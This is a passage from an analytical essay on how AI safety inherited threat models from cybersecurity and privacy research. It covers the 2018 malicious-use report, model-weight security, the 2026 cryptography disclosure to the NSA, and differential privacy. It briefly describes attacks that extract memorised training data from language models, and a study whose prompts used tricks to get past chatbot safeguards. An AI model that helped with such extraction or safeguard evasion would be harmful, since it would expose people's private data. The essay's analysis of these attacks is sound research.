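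The police force that uses a language model to keep a file on protest organisers meets none of these tests. It causes no extinction, the model makes no mistake, and the police already hold the power they use. The coups report comes closest to covering the case, because an elected leader who wanted to dismantle checks and balances would find such a file useful. But there is no coup if the government keeps the file for four years, frightens some people away from lawful protests and leaves office after losing an election.

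## Cybersecurity: the 2018 report on malicious use of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) includes an imagined case much like the police file on protest organisers. An office worker called Avinash, furious about corruption, writes long rants online, orders materials for a protest sign and buys smoke bombs to let off at the end of a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace and tells him that a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat.

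*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* does not say what kind of country Avinash lives in. The omission matters because the report elsewhere predicts that dictatorships and democracies will use AI in very different ways.

### Who wrote it

The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The organisers included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They invited experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable, which helped focus the report.

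Of the 26 authors, eleven worked at one of those two centres. Three worked at OpenAI, and two at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington. Only two worked for a computer security company, Endgame. Peter Eckersley came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against government surveillance. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016.

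Existential-risk researchers therefore sought out the security threat model themselves; it did not come from security engineers moving into AI safety in large numbers. One of the report's four main recommendations was to find best practices in fields with more experience of dual-use technology (technology with both beneficial and harmful uses), such as computer security, and import them into AI.

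### How AI changes an attack

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They judged harm from the victim's point of view, and their definition does not exempt governments. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mainly argues that AI reduces the effort an attack takes. Attackers usually have to choose between quality and quantity. A fraudster who studies each victim may be convincing but has time for only a few, while one who sends everyone the same message reaches millions but fools hardly any. If software studies the victims, attackers no longer have to choose. More people can then carry out attacks, and they can go after victims who were not worth the trouble before. Software also puts distance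 between attacker and victim, which may make some people more willing to do harm.

The same reasoning applies to surveillance. Existing systems could gather data on most citizens, but many authoritarian governments could not afford to use it efficiently. Officers could use AI to choose whom to watch and which recordings to review first.

| Domain | What an attack damages | Attackers in the examples |
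|---|---|---|
| Digital security | The secrecy, accuracy and availability of computer systems | Criminal gangs, state hackers |
| Physical security | People and infrastructure | Terrorists, an unidentified assassin |
| Political security | Truthful public debate and legitimate policymaking | Authoritarian governments, propagandists |

### Which governments threaten whom

Brundage and colleagues put "State use of automated surveillance platforms to suppress dissent" first in their list of political threats. They singled out China's government for its censorship and its plans for a social credit score. They thought states like China were deliberately using technology to shape political discussion, whereas in liberal democracies technology's effect on discussion emerged from the actions of companies, government and others. They also expected AI to give authoritarian regimes means of control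 that democracies would be unlikely to have as readily, because a democratic state may have limited legal authority over what people read, and the tools for influencing it belong to companies.

The report presents democracies mainly as victims of the political misuse of AI. Its executive summary describes the political threats as most significant in authoritarian states, but adds that they may also weaken the ability of democracies to "sustain truthful public debates". This treats false information as the main danger to a democracy and surveillance as mostly a problem for people living elsewhere.

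The report's countermeasures include detecting forged videos, authenticating images and teaching critical thinking. Brundage and colleagues said they had aimed these measures at protecting public discourse in democracies. The list also includes encryption, which, unlike most of the other measures, would protect citizens from their own government as well as from strangers.

In a few passages, the abuser might be a democracy. Brundage and colleagues mentioned the debate over intelligence agencies' use of citizens' data after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013. They noted that the same surveillance tools can catch terrorists or oppress ordinary citizens. They also thought attacks might give political institutions a justification for more authoritarian policies. But these remarks are brief, and none of the fictional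 scenarios identifies a democratic government as the abuser.

Brundage and colleagues treated governments as partners in their recommendations, the first of which was that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. They counted AI for criminal investigation and counterterrorism among the defences, and considered states' growing ability to stop crimes a key variable in whether defenders would keep up, though they added that such advances would not prevent authoritarian abuses. As a sign of government interest, they quoted Admiral Mike Rogers, then director of the NSA, who had said in answer to a question from one of them that AI was "foundational to the future of cybersecurity".

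Some of the report's omissions were deliberate. An appendix records that several people at the workshop considered the concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues set this aside because they had decided to cover direct misuse, not systemic threats. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't explain their treatment of democracies. Police who use AI to search a file on protesters are using it directly, so the case falls within their scope.

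### Red teaming and responsible disclosure

A red team is a group of experts who attack an organisation's systems with its permission, so that it can fix weak points before an enemy finds them. Workshop participants considered red teaming clearly valuable for AI.

In red teaming, the organisation commissions the attack, sets its limits and receives the results. If the police in the Avinash story hired a red team, the team would look for ways a protester could fool the software and report them to the police. Brundage and colleagues asked how red teaming might extend to political threats but did not answer.

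Responsible disclosure is the rule that people who find a flaw in someone else's software should tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and only then publish. The delay protects users as long as the maker wants to fix the flaw. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI needed its own version of the rule, whom researchers should notify, how long they should wait, and what would count as a repair.

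They also suggested sharing the most hazardous results only among vetted organisations. They proposed offering powerful models as an online service without releasing the code, so that the provider could set terms and limit large-scale abuse. In this case they did consider misuse by the trusted party, and warned that concentrating AI services in a few organisations could increase it. One of their research questions was how a user could tell whether a provider was malicious.

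### Accidents, misuse and structure

Brundage and colleagues distinguished malicious use from AI safety, which they described as concerned with unintended harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this division between accidents and misuse the prevailing approach and argued that it missed a great deal. Dafoe was also one of the 2018 report's 26 authors.

They objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The natural remedies are to deter that person or train a more careful engineer. But in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

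They gave the example of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking, so a better vision system would not have helped. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

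Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such causes structural. Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still debate how much this contributed to the war, but if it did, the railways caused harm while working as intended.

They also listed the erosion of privacy as a possible structural harm, since AI could make personal data easier to collect, share and sell. This describes the police file better than "accident" does, because the language model works properly. Whether the file is misuse depends on whose view of harm counts. The protesters might call it misuse, and by the 2018 definition they could be right, but the police would call it public order planning.

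Treating the file as a structural problem has a drawback. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Competition and cheap data may encourage a police force to keep a file on its critics, but somebody still decides to do it. Another participant pointed out that negligence falls between accident and misuse. Lawful surveillance can fall into a similar gap, because officials intend the surveillance but do not think of it as harm.

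### Keeping model weights from thieves

The idea of a malicious outsider also shaped later work on protecting the models themselves. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways in which someone might steal or misuse weights. Most of the team worked at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. They estimated which kinds of attacker could use each method, and proposed five levels of security to match five levels of attacker.

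The ranking starts with amateurs and rises through professional opportunists and crime syndicates to the routine operations of leading state agencies. The top level covers the few operations that the most capable states give the highest priority. Nevo and colleagues pictured each of these as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, backed by state powers such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

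The five-level ranking sorts attackers by capability, regardless of whether they are friendly, so the NSA would belong at the top alongside its Chinese and Russian counterparts. But the practical work that followed treats the American government as a defender. RAND later studied how the government and AI developers could strengthen security, drawing on lessons from the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five levels to the protection of research ideas and warns that leaks could erode technological leads. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for data centers where models could run safe from the most advanced nation-states.

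This division of roles is reasonable because criminals and foreign intelligence services steal secrets, and no company could be expected to hold off a billion-dollar state operation alone.

But the levels measure protection against theft, and a company's own government rarely needs to steal. It can buy access, seek a court order or pressure a supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Even a data centre at the highest security level would not protect against these methods, and its security could make misuse by the company or the government harder for outsiders to notice.

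Some of the same organisations were involved in 2018 and 2024. Nevo and colleagues thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, where one of the 2018 authors had worked. One of their two peer reviewers came from the Center for a New American Security. These links show contact between the two projects, but RAND had studied threats from foreign states for decades and hardly needed to get the idea from the 2018 report.

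### When the attacker is a government or a partner

Another tradition in security research focuses on the people being spied on. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigates spying on journalists, activists and opposition politicians. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, forwarded suspicious text messages to the group. It traced them to spyware made by NSO Group, an Israeli company that says it sells only to governments. In cases like this, the attacker is a government that bought the spyware.

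Citizen Lab has also investigated spying in democracies. In 2022 it reported that someone had used commercial spyware against at least 65 people connected with Catalan politics and civil society. It did not conclusively identify the culprit, but said that strong circumstantial evidence pointed to the Spanish authorities. Spain's intelligence chief reportedly told a parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 of them with a judge's approval. That approval may reassure people who trust courts to restrain democratic governments, although it made the spying lawful and did not prevent it.

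Julia Slupska made a similar argument about the home in *Safe at Home* (2019). Security researchers who study internet-connected locks, cameras and thermostats usually imagine a stranger breaking in. Slupska argued that this leaves out domestic abuse, where the attacker may live in the house, know the victim's habits and control the account. An abuser who owns the device can use it against the victim even when it works as intended. The internet engineers of 2003 also overlooked the possibility that a device's owner could be the attacker. In 2015, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway also criticised his own field for neglecting mass surveillance.

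This tradition weakens the claim that AI safety inherited its gap from cybersecurity. Citizen Lab published its findings on Mansoor before the Oxford workshop, and internet engineers had agreed in 2014 that mass surveillance was an attack. The organisers could have drawn on this work, and to some extent they did. Besides Eckersley, their guests included Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer and well-known critic of government surveillance, but nobody from Citizen Lab.

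The workshop followed Chatham House rules, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so we don't know whether Anderson or Eckersley raised the subject of democratic surveillance, or what the others replied. The report contains little about it. Since both men attended, the writers probably knew about the subject and chose the parts of cybersecurity that suited a workshop about "bad actors".

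### Telling the government first

In 2026 AI companies faced the kind of disclosure decision that Brundage and colleagues had discussed. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

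The case for telling the government first is strong. Ordinary disclosure relies on a product's maker to fix the flaw, but no maker can fix a flaw in the underlying mathematics. Everyone who relies on the affected cryptography has to replace it, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves expected to need several years, before they moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Publishing the details would have helped attackers immediately, before most defenders could benefit. A government can also warn many organisations at once, and a US agency had already set the standards they needed to adopt.

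The difficulty is that the NSA both protects networks and breaks codes. A software company that learns of a flaw in its product normally wants to fix it, but an intelligence agency may also want to use it. VandeHei (2026) noted in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some of the world's most advanced code-breaking takes place at the agency's headquarters compound. The Rupture Brief (2026) objected in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

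There is no public evidence that the NSA tried to keep the weaknesses for itself. According to VandeHei, it issued its public warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. But outsiders have little evidence to check the official account against. The Rupture Brief pointed out that the NSA's notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. VandeHei traced the private talks about the companies' progress back to the summer, but the companies have not published exact dates for their discoveries, so it is unclear how long the government knew before the public did.

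The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave anything further to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarized that report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* and noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

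The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued for continuing legitimate research because testing cryptography strengthens it, and slowing the research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. She is a professor at MIT, a Turing Award winner and a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption technology. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think that current encryption was failing, but she urged organisations to speed up their post-quantum preparation.

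Goldwasser's disagreement with the NSA is largely about how a rival would learn of the weaknesses. A pause leaves less to steal if China would have to steal them, but it mostly delays defenders if Chinese researchers are close to finding them independently. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser and added that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing their own research, though their argument may still be right.

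Eight years earlier, Brundage and colleagues had warned against repeating the history of government controls on cryptography. They expected officials to try similar controls on AI, since AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms with many legitimate uses, and advised avoiding such controls or adopting them very cautiously. They also wanted anyone who withheld AI research for security reasons to explain why publicly, so that others could judge the decision. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they look for weaknesses in cryptography but did not mention any limit on how the NSA could use the weaknesses they had found.

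## Privacy: how the holder of the data became the trusted party

In December 2015, two and a half years after Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's mass surveillance, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway told colleagues at a conference in Auckland that they shared the blame for it. He thought most of them did not feel that Snowden's disclosures had anything to do with them. In the accompanying essay, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) argued that cryptography always affects who has power over whom, so cryptographers are involved in politics whether they like it or not.

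In 2014, internet engineers agreed to treat mass surveillance as an attack. But Rogaway's essay suggests that academic cryptographers had stopped working on the threat decades earlier, while people in neighbouring fields continued to.

### Two papers and the people who cited them

In 1981 David Chaum, another cryptographer, asked how people could send email without anyone learning who was writing to whom. Ordinary encryption hides what a message says but not who sent it. Chaum proposed passing each message through a series of computers. The sender wraps the message in layers of encryption, one for each computer. Each computer removes its layer, waits for a batch of messages, and sends them on in a different order. Someone who watches the whole network, and even controls some of the computers, should still be unable to match senders with recipients. Chaum was open about his political motives,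 and in 1985 he warned of a "dossier society" in which computers would infer people's habits and associations from ordinary purchases.

A year after Chaum's paper, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a mathematical definition of secure encryption. They also proved that anyone who broke their scheme could solve a problem that mathematicians believed to be very hard. In 2026, Goldwasser argued against slowing research on cryptography.

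By October 2015 the two papers had similar numbers of citations on Google Scholar, 4,481 for Chaum's and 3,818 for Goldwasser and Micali's. Rogaway looked up where the ten most-cited papers citing each one had appeared. Nine of the ten that cited Goldwasser and Micali came from leading conferences on cryptography, theoretical computer science and computer security. The ten that cited Chaum came from venues that didn't specialise in cryptography, such as a mobile computing conference and a workshop on privacy tools, and none of those venues was on the other list.

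Rogaway rejected the explanation that mathematicians preferred Goldwasser and Micali's problem to Chaum's because Goldwasser and Micali gave exact definitions and Chaum did not. He pointed out that cryptographers had welcomed other ideas that began informally, including public-key encryption. They had also quickly accepted multiparty computation, which lets several people calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, although it is harder to define than Chaum's problem. Chaum's system could also be defined formally, but nobody published a definition until 2003.

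Rogaway thought the authors' motives explained more, though not everything. When he compared the introductions, he found that papers citing Goldwasser and Micali confidently presented scientific questions, while those citing Chaum presented social or political problems in a more reserved tone. He suspected that the "moral soul" of academic cryptography had moved to the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), an annual conference whose participants cared a great deal about surveillance.

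Rogaway's test is suggestive but small. He picked both papers to illustrate a view he already held, and he examined only twenty of the more than 8,000 citations. Chaum described a communications system, so researchers who build networks would probably have cited him whatever their politics. Rogaway also judged the tone of the introductions himself, knowing which group each belonged to. A better test would compare many pairs of papers on similar subjects, with someone else rating them.

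Rogaway also examined funding, using papers from CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference, that acknowledged outside funding from American sources. Fewer than 15 percent of them named the Department of Defense from 2000 to 2010, compared with 25 percent in 2011 and 65 percent from 2012 to 2015. Military money may well discourage research against surveillance, but this increase came too late to explain the original split. An NSA employee who attended a European cryptography conference in 1992 was already pleased with what the academics were working on, and reported, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes." In 1993 two cryptographers remarked on how little attention Chaum's problem was getting.

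### Suspicion of the state, trust in the data holder

"Hero or Villain", an article by Claudia Diaz, Omer Tene and Seda Gürses whose abstract is reprinted in *Privacy Enhancing Technologies?* (2013), distinguishes two kinds of privacy law. Constitutional privacy protects people from government surveillance and rests on distrust of the state. Information privacy law, which grew up over the following decades, regulates organisations that hold personal data. It gives them duties, such as keeping the data secure, and assumes that they will act as stewards of people's rights. Many engineers who build privacy tools instead treat the holder of the data as an adversary, because it is almost impossible to control how someone uses information once they have it.

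People can treat the holder of their data as a risk without having a low opinion of it. *In PETs we trust* (Diaz, 2015) points out that you may trust your electricity company to keep the lights on without trusting it to use your meter readings only for billing. Even an honest company can suffer a break-in, employ a dishonest worker or be forced by a government to hand over data.

Diaz also noted that data protection law explicitly exempts national security and law enforcement. An engineer who copies a threat model from such a law will therefore leave out much of what the state does, even without an opinion about whether governments deserve trust.

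### What differential privacy promises

Diaz excluded differential privacy from her study of privacy tools because she thought it relied on a central, trusted organisation. Differential privacy mathematically limits what anyone can learn about one person from the published results of an analysis. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes it as a promise from a "data curator" to each person in a database that allowing the curator to use their data in a study will not affect them, whatever other information people have.

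The curator keeps this promise by adding random noise to the results. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

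Suppose the police force with the file on protest organisers lets a university researcher ask how many of them live in a certain district. The true answer is 120 if Maria is in the file and 119 if she is not. Before replying, the police add a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. They choose an ε of 0.1, so the noise changes the answer by 10 on average.

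The researcher has a 30.3 percent chance of seeing a figure of 125 or more if Maria is in the file, and a 27.4 percent chance if she isn't. The first probability is about 1.105 (e^0.1) times the second, the largest ratio the definition allows. Even if the researcher knew every other name in the file and thought there was an even chance that Maria was in it, seeing the answer could make them at most 52.5 percent sure that she was.

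Maria has excellent protection from the researcher and none from the police, who still have her name.

### Rogaway's objection and Mironov's reply

Rogaway's main objection was that differential privacy treats the owner of the database as "the good guy" and the person querying it as the adversary. Based on the history of data breaches, he thought the main threat came from the owner and from anyone who obtained the whole database, whether by theft or through a secret government programme.

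He also objected that the definition considers harm only to individuals, although a loss of privacy can harm a whole community. In the police example, an accurate count of organisers in each district could help someone disrupt a protest movement without identifying any of its members. Another objection was that researchers tend to assume the data serve some public good and rarely mention the option of collecting less.

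Rogaway put these criticisms to Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy. Mironov replied that the roles in the mathematics need not match those in a business. An organisation that cares about privacy could make its own analysts go through a differentially private system, in effect treating its employees as adversaries. He also described a local model, in which people keep their own data, with no trusted curator. He said the definition of differential privacy does not depend on who holds the data.

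In a local model, for example, researchers might ask 10,000 people whether they went to a protest. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who went will say yes with a probability of three in four, and someone who didn't, one in four. If 3,000 people say yes, the researchers can estimate that 1,000 went, but they cannot tell whether any particular yes is true. The method satisfies the same formula, with an ε of about 1.1, and it protects people from the researchers as well as from everyone else.

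Rogaway accepted all this but did not think it changed much. He predicted that efficiency, familiarity, economics and the authorities' desire to hold data would almost always lead to a centralised design.

The survey's estimate would typically be wrong by about 70 people. With the same ε, a trusted curator who knew everyone's true answer could publish a count wrong by about one. An organisation could therefore prefer the central model simply because it wanted accurate statistics.

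Rogaway was largely right about the research. Dwork and Roth reported in the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, that the vast majority of the literature considers a single database that many people analyse. His prediction was too sweeping about practice. Large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The Census Bureau holds everyone's answers and adds noise before publishing. But Google had already used a local model to collect statistics from its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple later did something similar on iPhones.

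### From databases to language models

Differential privacy concerns how much one person's record changes the output of an analysis, a difference that an attacker can exploit. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in a dataset. If a hospital has trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that your neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that your neighbour has had cancer.

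OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a university course on differential privacy, traces these attacks from genetics to machine learning. A 2008 paper showed how to use someone's DNA and a genetic study's published averages to tell whether that person had taken part. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues applied the idea to models that companies offered as online services. A model tends to be more confident about examples it saw in training, so an attacker can submit a record and guess that it was in the training data if the model's confidence is above some threshold.

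In 2016 seven researchers, including Mironov, published a method of training neural networks with differential privacy. At each training step, the developer calculates how each example would change the model, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the combined change. Someone who later uses the model can learn little about any one example, but the developer usually still sees every example.

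Researchers then showed that attackers could recover the training data itself. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues reported extracting 600 memorised examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model (Neel and Chang, 2023, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*). They defined a passage as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation of that length. For example, the prompt "Their email address is" might lead a model to produce a real person's address. In a later test, researchers gave a model the beginnings of passages from its training data and counted how often it completed them exactly.

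In these experiments the adversary is a user who sends prompts, and the victim is someone whose data the developer collected. The developer is the trusted party, or at least falls outside the test, because it already has the data. In *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted illustrates extraction with a devil emoji that asks a model for its training data. Rogaway had complained about such pictures in 2015. He thought cryptographers who drew their adversaries as little devils would choose different problems from those who pictured a surveillance industry spending $53 billion a year. But Ted doesn't trust the developers either, and in the same post he accuses AI companies of lying about how often their models memorise data.

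This is fairly good evidence of inheritance, at least for research on the privacy of language models. The central model of differential privacy is older than these language models, and the methods brought its roles into this research. Some of the people also linked the research to AI safety. Tom Brown, one of twelve co-authors on the 2021 extraction paper, co-founded Anthropic that year. The inheritance also shows in citations. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on memorisation, cites the differential privacy textbook and the 2016 training method alongside the early work on extraction.

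But people also carried distrust of the data holder into machine learning. Brendan McMahan, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, led the 2017 paper that introduced federated learning, in which people's phones or computers train the model on their own data and send only the resulting model changes to a central server.

Memorisation probably got so much attention partly because researchers can measure it by counting the passages a model reproduces. *PANOPTICON* (2026) says it became privacy researchers' main concern for technical reasons: the training data were so large and unstructured, and the models' output was so hard to explain.

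Neel and Chang's survey shows how this can narrow a broader concern. They quote a 2023 White House order which warned that AI can help someone to "extract, re-identify, link, infer, and act on" private facts, such as who people are, where they go and what they want. The police could do all of that with other people's posts, even if the model had memorised nothing. But the research Neel and Chang cover on these risks is about models that memorise their training data and attackers who extract that data. They had said they would concentrate on technical work and leave most of the law and policy to others.

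### What 1,322 papers studied

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, measured how much research addressed each kind of privacy problem. They gathered papers published from 2016 to 2025 at eight leading conferences: three on machine learning, three on security and two on language processing. They started in 2016 because the method for differentially private training appeared that year.

They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to pick out papers about the privacy of modern AI systems, and it identified 1,322. To check its choices, the two of them labelled 150 papers by hand, 50 from each group of conferences. The model's choices matched their labels for all the security and language papers and for 96 percent of the machine-learning papers.

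GPT-4.1 then sorted these papers into five kinds of incident. Mireshghallah and Li had listed research topics for each kind and improved their instructions by testing them on small samples. In a final check on 50 papers, the model was right 96 percent of the time. Their taxonomy also has a "data viewer" column, which lists who gains access to the data in each case.

| What happens | Share of papers | Data viewers listed |
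|---|---|---|
| A model leaks its training data | 48.4% | Innocent users, malicious users, innocent bystanders |
| Chats leak through the provider, or users unknowingly agree to share them | 43.6% | Innocent bystanders, legal proceedings, malicious third parties |
| Someone uses a model to infer personal facts, such as where a photo was taken | 5.8% | Malicious users |
| A model leaks chats or documents while using other tools and data | 2.0% | Malicious third parties |
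| Someone uses a model to gather scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% | Malicious users |

The police file on protest organisers belongs mainly in the last row, because the model collects facts from public posts. About three of the 1,322 papers fall in that row.

The large shares are more reliable than the small ones. A random sample of 50 papers would contain only about four from the last three rows combined, so the final check is weak evidence of how well the model recognised them. If the model misclassified 4 percent of all the papers, about 53 would be wrong, and those three rows contain only 106. Such errors could change the small shares considerably, but they could hardly overturn the finding that the first two rows dominate.

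The result also depends on which conferences are counted. The last three rows made up 4.4 percent of the papers at machine-learning conferences, 13.4 percent at security conferences and 20 percent at language conferences. Mireshghallah and Li left out PETS, where Rogaway had found the people most concerned about surveillance. The count covers the most prestigious technical conferences, so privacy research as a whole may be less lopsided.

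Mireshghallah and Li think this attention was badly misplaced. They argue that models seldom reproduce text that appeared only a few times in their original training data, and they worry more about fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and often more sensitive datasets. Ted worries more about the original training, and says that larger models memorise more and less predictably. Ted also thinks differential privacy is the only robust defence, but that developers cannot apply it to text from the open web because they would need to know which text came from which person. If Ted is right, the many papers on memorisation address a serious, unsolved problem.

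### Nearly half the papers distrust the provider

The second row is evidence against the claim that privacy researchers simply learned to trust whoever holds the data, because much of the work in it tries to keep data away from a central company. Besides federated learning, it includes homomorphic encryption, which lets a company compute on data it cannot read, and models that run entirely on a user's device. In all of these, the provider is at least a potential adversary. This group makes up 43.6 percent of the papers, almost as large a share as the group on training data.

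However, Mireshghallah and Li note that most AI companies still collect conversations centrally, and that these techniques can make a service slower or harder to use, sometimes prohibitively so. They also found that the research did little about companies that obtain consent through confusing settings, or courts that demand records. Researchers in this area did imagine an untrustworthy provider, but companies mostly did not adopt the resulting designs. Cost and commercial interest explain that better than inherited ideas do.

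A technique that protects people from a company can also make government surveillance look more acceptable. Rogaway quotes a 2014 interview in which Dan Kaufman of DARPA, the US military's research agency, imagined a use for homomorphic encryption. Organisations would collect everyone's data in encrypted form, and an agency with a court's approval could search it and learn only how many people matched. If twelve people matched, for example, the court and the agency would each use a key to reveal their names.

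Rogaway called the idea nonsense, partly because it was unclear who would hold which key. Kaufman might have answered that a system with two keys is better than one that lets officials read everything. But his scheme still has somebody collecting everyone's data, and uses encryption to make people comfortable with that.

### Who is missing from the list of viewers

The "data viewer" column does not mention government surveillance. The nearest entry is "legal proceedings", which covers subpoenas and evidence in lawsuits. Mireshghallah and Li's main example is a private dispute, The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which a court ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve users' chats, including deleted ones.

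They do mention the state elsewhere, warning that companies may be required to keep data without users finding out, through national security letters (demands for records that American investigators can issue without a judge) and other official requests. This describes the government as a reason for keeping data, but not as someone who reads it. Another passage presents the US Navy and the House of Representatives as organisations that needed protection, citing their bans on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model on their networks.

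Mireshghallah and Li use the "democratization" of surveillance to mean that ordinary people can now do what once took skill and money. Their examples include stalkers, and strangers who work out where someone took a photo. They list the viewer in such cases as a "malicious user". A police officer who did the same thing would fit that description only if we considered the officer malicious.

It would be a mistake to read too much into one column, which also omits the provider, even though Mireshghallah and Li spend several pages criticising providers and report that Google's human reviewers read some users' conversations. They were classifying incidents, and a company that reads chats under its own terms, or an agency that obtains them lawfully, may not look like an incident. Still, they wrote the paper to broaden the field's view of privacy, and even their broader list has no obvious place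 for lawful government surveillance.

Research since their count has examined some of the neglected problems. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examines the providers themselves by tracking how their privacy policies change. It extends an existing scheme for classifying website policies by adding a category for the use of data to train models. *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) summarises studies of whether models share information appropriately. Many of these use contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum under which a fact may be fine to tell a doctor but not an employer. This approach could cover the state, since it always takes into account who receives the information.

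*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) comes closest to the police example. The researchers wrote 110 requests for help with surveillance, each describing a different situation. Half were plain instructions an ordinary user might type, and half used tricks to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The researchers then compared the chatbot's output with documented surveillance practice. Here the model is a tool for watching people, and whether it has memorised anything about them matters much less.

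Other recent work continues the older line of research. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) criticizes researchers for studying each kind of attack separately, under different assumptions about the attacker. It proposes a common threat model, but one built to connect attacks on models, including membership inference and data extraction. None of these papers repeats Mireshghallah and Li's count, so it is too early to say whether the proportions have changed.

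AI safety also gives companies a reason to keep more data. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic could keep conversations that its automated safety checks had flagged for up to two years, and the scores from those checks for up to seven years. Such checks look for content such as violence and help with biological or chemical weapons. Mireshghallah and Li acknowledge that running models on people's own devices could make abuse harder to detect.

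The two threat models conflict. A company that wants to catch someone designing a toxin has to be able to read what users write, and a government can demand whatever the company stores. If the company could not read its users' conversations, both a protest organiser and the person designing the toxin would be safer from the police.

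## Content moderation: the hazard lists that chatbots are tested against

Companies that run chatbots check users' messages and the chatbot's answers against lists of forbidden content. Social media companies had forbidden most of the same things years earlier. Content moderation's influence on AI is documented more clearly than that of any other older field, because the engineers who wrote the new lists named the moderation tools they started from.

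### How platforms came to judge users

When Dave Willner joined Facebook's moderation team in 2009, its written guidance was about a page long. The page listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, without explaining why. Willner described this to the legal scholar Kate Klonick for "The New Governors" (2018), her study of how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderate speech. A page of examples can work for a small team with a shared sense of what is wrong, but it fails when thousands of reviewers in several countries have to reach the same decision about the same photo, so Facebook wrote detailed rules.

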